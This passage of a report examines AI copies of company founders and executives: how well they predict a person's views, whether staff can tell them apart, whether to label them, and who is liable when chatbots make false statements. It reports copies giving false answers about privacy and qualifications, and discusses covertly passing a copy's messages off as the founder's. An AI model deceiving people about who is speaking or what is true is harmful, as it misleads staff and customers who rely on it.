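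The double gave a false answer about privacy, which is a basic fact about its owner's product and not a matter of judgement. It may have given this answer because many online services do promise privacy. A caller who believed it could have revealed something they wanted to keep private. Quayside should not use a language model to answer questions about who reads the chat. An ordinary program can recognise these questions and return a fixed answer that a person has checked.

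### The 85% figure

The most encouraging result for opinions comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life and views. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer the General Social Survey as that person. The participants answered the same survey themselves, then again two weeks later.

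The second round matters because people don't always agree with themselves. If Joan gives a different answer to a fifth of the questions two weeks later, it would be unfair to expect a copy to match all her first answers. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the copy matches}}{\text{share that the person matches two weeks later}}$$

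If the copy matches 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the result is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The study's averages were 68.85% and 81.25%.

The copies therefore got almost a third of the answers wrong, not 15%. The ratio also makes copies of inconsistent people look more accurate than they are. If someone repeats only 60% of their answers, a copy that matches 51% of that person's answers still scores 0.85, despite being wrong about half the time. Brunet also points out that the figure covers only answers to a questionnaire.

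Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added survey answers as a source. The last column below shows each average divided by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers in the rerun.

| Method | Survey answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Copy with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
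| Copy with the interview and earlier survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Always guessing the most common answer would get a normalised accuracy of 0.75, as the first row shows, so a high score can mean little. But the copies do much better than that. The best closed 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the accuracy of that guess and people's own consistency, or about two thirds. This is the strongest evidence that a copy can learn an individual's opinions.

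One reason is that the interviews often contained information that helped answer the survey questions. Park and colleagues estimate that an interview contains the answer to about one question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The length and style of the transcripts had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers removed 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they instead replaced the full transcripts with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell to 68.7%. Joan's turns of phrase therefore probably add little to a prediction of her opinions.

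### Funhouse mirrors

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each copy all of one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The same people and their copies then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The researchers registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not pick out the favourable ones afterwards.

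The two main measures were accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the difference between the person's answer and the copy's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a copy that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question had copies that also gave higher answers.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation |
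|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Five hundred answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a generic model. Compared with a model that knew the person's age, income, politics and so on, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation improved more but remained low, at 0.197, so the copies' answers accounted for about 4% of the variance between people. If answers follow a bell curve, someone using the copies to guess which of two people gave the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

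The correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose Joan rates the importance of a feature at 2 and another founder rates it at 4. Generic copies answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by 1. Better-informed copies answer 3 and 5, which are also wrong by 1 but put the two founders in the right order. That order may be useful to a market researcher, but Joan's engineers want her answer.

Peng and colleagues identified five ways the copies distorted people. The last column of the table is a guess at how each might affect a founder persona.

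| Distortion | What the researchers found | Possible effect on a copy of Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Answers varied too little, and were closer to the generic model's than to the person's | Sensible advice that any consultant might give |
| Stereotyping | Answers stayed close to those of a copy that knew only demographic facts | The opinions of a typical software founder |
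| Representation bias | Copies were more accurate for educated, well-paid and politically moderate people | Better than average, unless her views are unusual |
| Ideological bias | Copies trusted people more and were more favourable to technology | Too much enthusiasm for automating customer support |
| Hyper-rationality | Copies knew too much and reasoned too consistently | No trace of the mistakes she tends to make |

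Other models gave similar results. The best version, GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output switched off, reached a correlation of 0.232, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested newer open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the same group's earlier answers. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations on single questions were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

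Some evidence points the other way. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built copies of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59, which would put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. The copies answered held-back questions from the same survey that supplied their information. Someone's answers about work and family probably predict their other answers on those topics much better than their reaction to a hiring algorithm. The rerun by Park and colleagues also reversed one of the distortions. Copies based on interviews and surveys agreed more with their own person (73%) than with a generic model (64%).

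Results are better when the questions are close to material the copy already has. A persona given Joan's notes on databases may predict her view of another database quite well, but that would be weak evidence that it could predict whether she would accept an offer for the company.

### How an average answer scores well

Some of the accuracy that studies report has nothing to do with the individual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, published in August, explain why by splitting an answer into parts. For person $p$ and question $i$,

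$$x_{pi} = m_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question, $a_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, $b_{pi}$ is their lasting view on this question, and $e_{pi}$ is chance variation that would differ next week.

Suppose founders rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to delay a release to fix a rare bug. The average is 60, and Joan answers 20. Of that 40-point gap, 10 points come from her tendency to give lower answers than other founders on every question, 25 from her specific dislike of delays, and 5 from a bad morning. A copy that answers 60 gives the average founder's answer and captures none of these differences.

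A copy that always gives the average answer can still score well. Suppose Joan answers 20 questions on a 100-point scale, and her answers are 5 points from the average on 16 of them and 40 points away on the other four. The copy's mean error is (16 × 5 + 4 × 40) / 20 = 12 points, or 88% accuracy. But it is 40 points off on the four questions where people would need Joan's own judgement rather than a standard answer.

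Ahn and colleagues checked four public data sets, including the one from Peng and colleagues. In all four, predicting that each person would give the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The comparison slightly favours the simple rule, which used the actual averages, while the model had to estimate them. But it shows that a high accuracy score doesn't prove that a copy reflects anything specific to the person it imitates.

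They then looked at what the models missed, using 49 questions that people had answered twice. Of the variance in people's departures from the average, 61.2% was stable, so chance explains less than half of it. Views on particular questions, the $b_{pi}$ in the formula, made up 54.8 of those 61.2 points. The model recovered about a tenth of that, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

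How well the model recovered people's views depended heavily on the subject. Its answers captured 13.4 points of the variance on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4 on 29 questions about other subjects, even though people's views on those were nearly as stable. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the descriptions lacked the right information or the model failed to use it. A simple statistical model made better predictions from the same records, but it had also learned from other people's answers to each question.

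Fine-tuning on people's earlier answers made this worse. In the data from Peng and colleagues, it widened the spread of the copies' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the copies looked much more like a group of real people. But the variance they captured in people's particular views fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, because most of the added variety didn't match how the real people differed. A founder persona with the same fault would sound more opinionated than an ordinary chatbot, but fewer of its opinions would be the founder's.

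Social-media posts, a common source for commercial copies, may not supply what is missing either. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, a paper from November, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and neither did adding more of them. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave answers close to the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Still, founders who pay for a copy of themselves are unlikely to have average personalities, and an average error across all users would hide how poorly the models can match people at the extremes.

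### From opinions to decisions

What people say about themselves is an imperfect guide to what they do. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' choices differed from the participants' by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Interviews and surveys had made the copies' survey answers much more accurate, but they did not improve the copies' choices in the games. Copies given this material reflected differences between people slightly less well than copies given only demographic facts.

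Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture people's values but not whether they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Founders' talks could have the same weakness. A founder may tell every audience that she never compromises on quality, then ship a faulty release because the company has six weeks of cash left.

Copies also tend to leave out people's mistakes. Zhang and Ma looked for 16 effects, mostly well-known biases, that the human participants had shown. The copies reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model. People tend to keep going with something because of what they have already spent on it, but this sunk-cost effect was reversed in all but one of the models. If Joan spent a year building a map of marina berths that nobody uses, she might refuse to drop it, while her copy would probably drop it at once.

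Staff who use the copy to rehearse a proposal, as Uber's do with the copy of their chief executive, need to know what the boss will say, even when the boss is wrong and the copy's own advice might well be better. Tests of management skill therefore don't measure how closely the copy matches the boss. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has AI agents run a simulated business and examines, for instance, how much of their advertising budget goes to the channel that works best for each group of customers. If an agent finds the best channel when Joan would have missed it, it is a less accurate copy of her even though it manages better.

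The closest test of judgement in a new situation concerns a much smaller decision. Ye, Chen and colleagues built copies of 710 people who had talked to strangers on video calls (*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, 2026). They built each copy without one of that person's calls, then had the copies of the two people on that call talk to each other and asked each copy how much it liked the other. The real people had answered the same question after their call.

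The simulated conversations were useful. The average of the two copies' ratings correlated at 0.28 with the real average, against 0.32 when the same model read the real conversation. The copies were much worse as individual judges, identifying which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, about chance. Comparing how the two people usually rated strangers gave the right answer in 56%. When the researchers told a copy its owner's usual rating, it relied on that number instead of weighing it against the conversation.

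Ye and colleagues also tried to make the copies talk more like their owners, using an adapter trained on the participants' speech and a personal adjustment to each copy's activations. This did not help in the planned test, and in a second, exploratory round it lowered the correlation with real ratings by 0.18. Some of that drop came from poor conversation, since copies with the adapter repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls. A cleaner imitation might do no harm, but they found no sign in either round that a closer match to the owner's voice leads to better judgement.

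Learning from past judgements was more promising. The researchers trained a small statistical model on 574 other calls to estimate how people turn an impression into a rating. It combined a copy's answers to seven questions, such as whether it had felt liked, with the owner's questionnaire and earlier ratings. This improved the predictions, although the gain fell just short of statistical significance on the main comparison they had specified in advance. Few companies keep the equivalent for a founder, which would be a record of her past decisions that included the options, what she knew at the time and what she chose.

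### How far this carries over to founders

No published study seems to compare a copy's decisions with those of the executive it imitates. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) discusses "manager clone agents" that would extend a particular manager's decision-making through a company, but it covers their opportunities and risks rather than their accuracy. Forecasts of how closely a copy would match a founder therefore have to rely on studies of survey participants and volunteers.

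The nearest case is a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who left a large body of writing. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They asked him ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best. Then they had 425 people try to pick out Dennett's answer. This measured how much the model's answers resembled his, not whether it took the same positions. Founders also put less of their reasoning in writing than philosophers do, because they often make a decision in a meeting and record only the result.

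The studies give little reason to think that more text would make a copy much more accurate, though founders leave far more of it than survey participants. Nine years of email could run to hundreds of times the length of a two-hour interview. But Park and colleagues lost only 2.3 points when they discarded most of each interview, and Kinzinger and Hartmann found that adding information helped less and less. In Zhang and Ma's test of personality questions, using only the most relevant information worked almost as well as using all of it. To predict which database Joan would choose, ten emails in which she chose one will be more useful than a thousand about invoices.

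The kind of text matters too. According to Axios, executives upload their writings, keynote speeches, interviews and sometimes their meetings. Several of these sources misrepresent the person in ways that survey answers don't:

- *Public* statements are for an audience. When a journalist asks about layoffs, the answer shows what the founder was willing to say, and perhaps what a lawyer advised.
- *Edited* text leaves out hesitation. A polished article gives one confident reason where the founder may have had three doubtful ones.
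- *Ghostwritten* text may contain somebody else's judgement. A copy trained on posts from a service such as Imagine AI is partly a copy of the ghostwriter.
- *Out-of-date* text supports views the founder has dropped.

Ghostwriting could become a bigger problem as companies use more personas. If Quayside's marketing persona drafts posts in Joan's name and somebody later adds them to the CTO persona's documents, the CTO persona will learn opinions that Joan approved in a hurry but didn't form herself. Quayside could prevent this by labelling every document with who wrote the first draft.

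Private email has fewer of these faults and is more likely to contain real decisions. But the messages that best show how Joan decides are often about prices, staff and disputes, so using them to make the copy more accurate conflicts with keeping them confidential. A document store that holds her design discussions and checks each reader's permissions is a reasonable compromise for a CTO persona. It leaves out her decisions about money and people, so the persona should not answer questions about those.

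### Scoring a copy of Joan

Quayside can measure fidelity itself for the price of a few hours of Joan's time. It would write 40 questions about decisions she has not yet discussed in any document the persona can read, each with three or four possible answers. Joan would answer before seeing the persona's choices, then answer again two weeks later without looking at her first answers. The company would put the same questions to the persona and to the same model with only a job description. The results might look like this:

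| Who answers | Matches with Joan's first answers | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joan, two weeks later | 34 of 40 | 1.00 |
| CTO persona | 28 of 40 | 0.82 |
| Same model, nothing about Joan | 26 of 40 | 0.76 |

This persona matched Joan's answers on two more questions than a model given no information about her, a gap that could easily be chance. A vendor could still truthfully advertise it as 82% as consistent with Joan as she is with herself.

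The 14 questions that the generic model got wrong are more revealing, because Joan's view on them differs from the obvious one. Suppose the persona matched her on 5 of them, so it must have missed 3 of the 26 that the generic model got right. Suppose also that a senior engineer who has worked with Joan for years answered the same 14 and matched her on 10. Her staff would then do better to ask the engineer when Joan is away.

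A persona with these scores could still be useful for the first three rows of the table at the start of this section, as long as it kept them separate from the fourth. Delphi's strictest setting roughly maintains this separation, but its predictive setting does not. If someone asked about the payment supplier, Joan's persona could quote what she wrote in March about buying software, give the date and a link, and pass the decision about this supplier to her.

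## Can employees tell the copy from the person, and do they mind?

If the CTO persona answers Quayside's engineers in Joan's name, only some of the messages they get from "Joan" will be hers. Few studies have tested whether people can distinguish a message written by someone they know from one written by an AI copy of that person, and the best-known test took place inside a company.

### The Wade test

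In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) trained an AI on a chief executive's earlier communications and had his employees judge which answers were really his. Gaskell's *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking To Was Really A Bot?* describes the firm as a technology company with 800 employees. In the Wade test, a machine has to pass for a particular person among people who work for him, rather than just pass for a human, as in the original Turing test.

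The employees identified the AI's answers correctly 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they recognised some answers and guessed the rest, they would have recognised only 18 in 100 and got 41 of the other 82 right by luck.

The study is from 2024, so the copy ran on a model that is now old. Later tests have used chats instead of single answers, which gives people more evidence to judge by.

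### Three minutes with a friend

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) had 114 people chat by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI copy of that person, then say which it was. The best copy passed as the person in 44% of chats. It was a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's message history and connected to a store of summarised memories.

The real people passed in only 71% of their chats; in the other 29%, participants mistook a friend, relative or colleague for a machine. If half the chats had been with the best copy and half with the real person, participants would have been right about 63% of the time, not much better than the employees in the Wade test.

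Copies that relied on a prompt did worse. The best, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed in 25% of chats, and the one built on GPT-4o passed in 5%. A copy fine-tuned on 500 examples did no better than the prompted Claude. The prompted copies tended to be too polished and enthusiastic, while the fine-tuned ones sometimes changed the subject for no reason. But each prompt included only one sample conversation of 15 to 38 messages, so a persona with a page of well-chosen samples might do better.

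In their November 2026 study, Wellyanto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one researcher's autobiography, a personality profile and a searchable archive of his messages, without fine-tuning the model. Twenty of his friends each chatted with the researcher and his copy at once for up to ten minutes, discussing how to defuse a bomb in a museum and get everyone out. The friends thought the impostor was another person. Thirteen of the 20 picked the real researcher, but distinguishing a success rate like that from guessing would take roughly 50 chats. When asked afterwards, six said they had suspected an AI was involved.

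The researchers also tested how well people imitate each other without AI. In 30 rounds among groups of friends, the judges picked the right person only 17 times. Those who picked the wrong one were 72% confident on average. An engineer's certainty that he would recognize Joan's writing is therefore weak evidence that he could.

People usually recognized the copy because it overdid the imitation. It used too many emojis and opened with "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. One friend called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't react, because the real man "would've pushed back". An engineer unsure whether Joan or her copy is writing might learn more by proposing something foolish than by studying the phrasing. This test may not work for long, because the copy's instructions to stay on topic may have kept it from arguing, and a vendor can change those instructions.

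How well the reader knows the person also matters. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the volunteer's friends most often ranked his real answers first, but five strangers who knew only his basic profile preferred one copy's answers to his. A copy that Joan's senior engineers would catch might therefore convince a marina manager who has met her twice. New employees, like the marina manager, know the person less well than the engineers do, and at Salomon they were the heaviest users of the chief executive's persona.

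Everyday readers would probably do worse than any of these judges, who knew they were looking for a fake. But everyday readers would often have more than ten minutes, and could check what "Joan" said against what they know about the company. The newer tests all used models from 2024, and no published test seems to have used one of the much stronger models available now.

### What suspicion does to an answer

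In the Wade test, employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed the AI had written it, whether or not it had. By itself, this doesn't show that the belief lowered the rating, because finding an answer unhelpful might have led employees to believe the AI wrote it.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a general audience. They used public statements by several chief executives and statements from an AI imitating them, and controlled how each statement was labelled. People rated the statements labelled as AI as less helpful, again regardless of who had really written them. This is good evidence that the label itself accounts for some of the lower ratings, although people reading a stranger's public statements may react differently from employees with a question for their boss.

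Readers have good reason to discount answers from Joan's copy, since copies are often wrong about what the person would say. But people in the second study also marked down genuine statements that were mislabeled, so they weren't just detecting poor answers.

Research by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman suggests that how employees react to AI-assisted writing depends on the kind of message. They studied messages supervisors write with AI's help, a milder case than a copy that answers by itself. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 95% of people considered a supervisor's message professional when AI had helped only a little, compared with 69–73% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. SciTechDaily reports that AI can suit reminders and factual announcements, but that praise, congratulations and personal feedback are better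 written with minimal AI help.

### Hidden or labelled?

Joan might be tempted to avoid the penalty by not telling anyone which answers come from the copy. Suppose the copy writes 20 of every 100 messages that staff receive in her name, and staff find out that it writes some of them but not which ones. Suppose also that they recognise her real messages 59% of the time, the same rate at which employees in the Wade test recognised the AI's.

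| Who wrote the messages | Staff suspect the copy | Staff believe it is Joan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Joan | 33 | 47 | 80 |

Staff would suspect 45 messages, 33 of which Joan would have written herself. They would probably suspect fewer if they knew that the copy wrote only a fifth of her messages, but that wouldn't help much. Under a standard statistical model of such judgements, about 14 of the 20 messages that looked most artificial to them would still be hers.

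Hiding the copy therefore avoids the penalty only if nobody at the 12-person firm ever notices. If someone does, most of the penalty falls on messages that Joan wrote herself. Employees might also resent the copy. In a survey of 1,000 UK employees by the business publication Raconteur and the research firm Attest, 43% said they feel deceived when senior leaders rely on AI-generated communications, and 25% viewed such messages positively.

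Labelling the copy's messages is better for Joan, whatever the law requires. Labels limit the loss to the 20 messages the copy wrote, provided staff trust that everything without a label comes from her. A single unlabelled answer from the copy could undo that trust. Quayside should therefore have the software add the label automatically, and give the copy no access to Joan's email or chat account.

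A label on the copy doesn't cover messages that Joan drafts with AI and sends herself. She could tell staff that she sometimes does this for announcements but never for thanks, criticism or bad news.

### What managers and workers imagined

People may object to dealing with a copy even when it is labeled. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* explored this in six two-hour workshops on "manager clone agents" with 13 managers and 10 workers. Each participant wrote a short story about a future workplace where managers use such copies, and the others responded as if they worked there.

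The participants imagined four roles for a copy. It could stand in for an absent manager. In one story, a marketing manager with a family emergency sends her copy to a meeting with her talking points. It could also carry information up and down the hierarchy, including complaints that workers don't dare to make in person. It could handle routine approvals for leave, expenses and invoices, which one manager thought would cut her workload by 10–15%. And it could extend the manager's coaching to more people by answering common questions and alerting the real manager when it couldn't help.

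Managers and workers both worried about being blamed for something the copy said. Managers imagined returning to find themselves responsible for statements they had never approved, while workers expected to be blamed for following its advice. Some managers also wondered what their job was for if a copy could do it. Workers worried about losing contact with the person who decides on promotions. One said she uses weekly updates and casual chats to make a good impression and show what her work has achieved.

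Participants mostly accepted a copy that passed on information or applied settled rules, but many objected when it replaced a conversation between two people. Some workers said they would take that as a sign their work was unimportant. One asked of a manager who couldn't be bothered to deal with him at all, "why would I respect you?" Another said he could negotiate with his manager about which conversations to delegate, but wanted the real person wherever emotional intelligence mattered.

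They disagreed about onboarding. A vice-president considered the sessions "repetitive and a waste of time" and would have handed them over to a copy completely. A worker early in her career said that new employees in particular need a human. Axios reports that some executives already use copies to talk to new employees about company culture.

Several participants preferred a cartoon figure or a plain voice to a lifelike double because these seemed less deceptive. Some proposed a protected right to ask for a human. One manager was comfortable with a copy "clarifying what's already there" but not with one that created new responses. This view is another reason to let the CTO persona quote Joan's past decisions but not make new ones.

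These were stories about an imagined technology, told by people aged 24 to 45, so they are better evidence of what people might object to than of how common those objections are. People may also get used to a copy, or dislike it for reasons nobody in the workshops thought of.

### What the polls and the bosses say

In a LinkedIn poll, Henley Business School asked people whether an AI version of their chief executive would make them feel more connected. Carr reports in *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?* that 3% said more connected, 68% said less, 23% said it would depend on how the tool was used, and 6% were unsure.

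Carr calls it a "quick straw poll" and doesn't give the number of votes. Respondents were LinkedIn users who chose to vote, so they weren't a representative sample of employees, and they were imagining a copy rather than describing one they had used. Her article also discusses Meta's plans for a copy of Zuckerberg alongside its reported plan to cut one job in ten, which isn't a neutral setting for the idea. The poll suggests that a copy is a poor way to make staff feel close to their boss, but it can't support an estimate of how many employees would object.

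Many leaders seem to have similar doubts. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) ran four preregistered studies with 2,507 participants in total for *Delegating (or not) to machines*, which appeared online in July 2026. In the first, 206 US managers considered whether to ask their staff for feedback themselves or through an AI assistant. Leaders in all four studies were reluctant to use the assistant, mainly because they felt expected to show employees they cared. They were more reluctant to delegate to an AI than to a human assistant, and most reluctant when the subject was sensitive.

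The assistants in these studies acted for a leader but did not necessarily imitate one, so people might react differently to a copy. Still, the results suggest that the executives who have built copies of themselves are not typical, and that their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what other managers would want.

### Access and rehearsal

The best argument for a copy is that most employees of a large company will never get a meeting with its chief executive. If Jeremy Allaire gave each of Circle's 1,000 employees half an hour, it would take him 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. For most of them, the only realistic alternative to asking the copy is not asking at all. The experiments on labels don't test that choice, because they compare an answer labelled as AI with the same kind of answer labelled as human. An answer can lose some of its value by being labelled as AI and still be much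 better than no answer.

The poll's question about feeling connected also leaves out much of what staff would use a copy for. An engineer who asks why the company chose a certain database wants a reason and perhaps a link. Some workers in the workshops said they hesitate to bother busy managers, and some expected to find a copy easier to approach.

This argument is much weaker at Quayside. Joan could give each of her 11 colleagues half an hour in less than a day. Her copy would be useful while she is travelling, or for questions about code she wrote nine years ago, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a boss they could never otherwise meet. If she started sending people to it when she was in the office, they might reasonably take offence. Kenny Pyle of SHRM has expressed a larger hope, that a sufficiently reliable copy of a chief executive could make layers of management unnecessary. A firm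 of 12 has no such layers, and some people in the workshops feared a flatter company.

Employees at a company of any size can use the copy to rehearse, and this avoids most of the concerns above. An employee who tries out a proposal on the copy before meeting Joan knows she is talking to an AI, and she still gets the meeting. Labeling the copy as an AI makes it little less useful to her, because she wants to hear objections, and a good objection helps whether it comes from Joan or the copy. If the copy raises an objection that Joan wouldn't have, the employee has only prepared an extra answer.

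A copy that approves proposals too easily is a bigger problem, because employees then go into the meeting overconfident. Since copies may not object where the real person would, the employee should ask the copy for the three most serious problems with her proposal instead of asking whether Joan would approve it.

She also won't show the copy a bad first draft unless the rehearsal is private. One worry in the workshops was that copies would make people feel watched, and some products let the owner read every conversation. Before Quayside tells staff that Joan won't see their rehearsals, it would have to turn that feature off for those conversations or choose a vendor that lets it do so.

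## Who consents to the copy, and who answers for what it says?

On April 24, 2026, an AI clone of Sam Sidhu, chief executive of the Pennsylvania bank Customers Bancorp, opened the bank's quarterly earnings call, and investors took it for him. *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the clone spoke for nearly half an hour about loans, deposits, a bad apartment-development deal and AI. It said that the bank's 500 AI agents and GPT queries did as much work as 15 employees could. Sidhu then came on the line and said that his prepared remarks had been "delivered by my AI clone, not read by me" (Burleigh, *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone*, 2026). He took the analysts' questions himself, and the chief financial officer said that he had given his own presentation without a clone.

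Sidhu called it a first for a public company's earnings call. But PYMNTS's *Executives Using AI Avatars Face a Patchwork of Regulations* describes the chief executives of Klarna and Zoom doing much the same in May 2025, and Zoom was already a public company. Both executives told their audiences that an avatar was speaking.

A copy is safest when it reads from a script, because lawyers and accountants can check every sentence beforehand and the software adds only the voice. Nobody can check a live answer before the listener hears it. If a listed US company's copy answered one analyst's question with an unpublished sales figure, the company could breach Regulation FD, which forbids giving important information to selected investors or analysts before the public.

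A script can still be wrong, and the company is responsible for it whoever reads it aloud. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that US states now require companies to publish more about their AI, and that a company faces claims under two sets of laws when those documents contradict what it tells investors. Someone could check a statement like the figure of 15 employees against such documents. Amernic and Craig, in *When AI writes the CEO's speech, who's really leading?*, ask whether shareholders could sue after trading on an inaccurate speech that a language model wrote, and argue that a chief executive should disclose any use of AI in writing one. Sidhu's admission about who read his remarks did not cover who wrote them.

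### When a persona's words bind the company

A company can act only through others, so the law has rules for whose words count as the company's own. An employee can bind it with *actual authority*, meaning the company gave permission, or *apparent authority*, meaning the company's conduct led an outsider to believe it had. If Quayside introduces someone to marinas as its head of pricing and he agrees to £280 a month, Quayside normally has to honour that price, even if Joan had privately told him never to go below £310.

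An AI persona can't be an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, started from that premise in its draft statement on AI harms, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Since the persona can't be held liable, a court looks at what the company did with it. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that, under the final statement, a company may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it adopted, authorised or held out the output as its own. Putting a persona on the company website under the founder's name looks very much like holding out its output as the company's own. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, however, that the statement, from July 2026, isn't legally binding.

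If the persona makes a promise, the company may have a contract with the customer. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. English courts ask how a reasonable person would have understood the offer. If the sales persona quoted a marina £280, the marina could probably hold Quayside to that price, since £280 is a believable discount from £400. A quote of £4 would be an obvious mistake, and a customer usually can't enforce an offer it knew was a mistake.

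If a persona makes a false statement, the company may have to pay for the resulting loss. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

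The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It was also based on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show careful testing might have a stronger defense.

### What courts have said since

A German appeal court went further in May 2026. In April 2025, the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, told a visitor that the company's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification. When asked again, the chatbot gave them two other titles that don't exist in Germany. The judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, is especially relevant to personas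 because the chatbot worked by retrieval. An outside firm had built it, and Aesthetify said the chatbot's document store held only the company's own website texts and FAQs. Both sides agreed that those texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. But the website did mention specialist titles held by other doctors at the company, which may have caused the error.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the company's conduct. The court in Hamm rejected this, partly because the company had quickly added an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist) after the complaint, and the false answers stopped. The judges took this as proof that the company had controlled the chatbot all along. They ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and allowed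 an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Firms still have reason to fix a faulty persona, even if the fix can be used as evidence of control, because uncorrected answers would go on misleading people.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as holding the doctors liable, but the order is against their company, Aesthetify. The directors would face detention only if the company broke the order. DLA Piper also suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, or liability without fault. That fits the Hamm order better than *Moffatt*, where the airline lost because it had been careless.

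Other cases concern false statements about outsiders. Quayside would face such a case if its CTO persona told a marina that a rival's payment service leaks card numbers. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI Overview, the summary above its search results, that wrongly said a publisher ran subscription scams. German law normally holds a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone reports a clear violation, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). The court denied Google that protection because the overview made claims that appeared in none of its sources. Under the headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), such overviews are the operator's own content.

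Google had argued that users could check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) compares the dispute to the old distinction between a telephone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, and a newspaper, which chooses what it prints. A company with a founder persona is even more like the newspaper, because it chooses the persona's documents, name and voice. Readers also have more reason to rely on the persona, since they would expect the founder to know.

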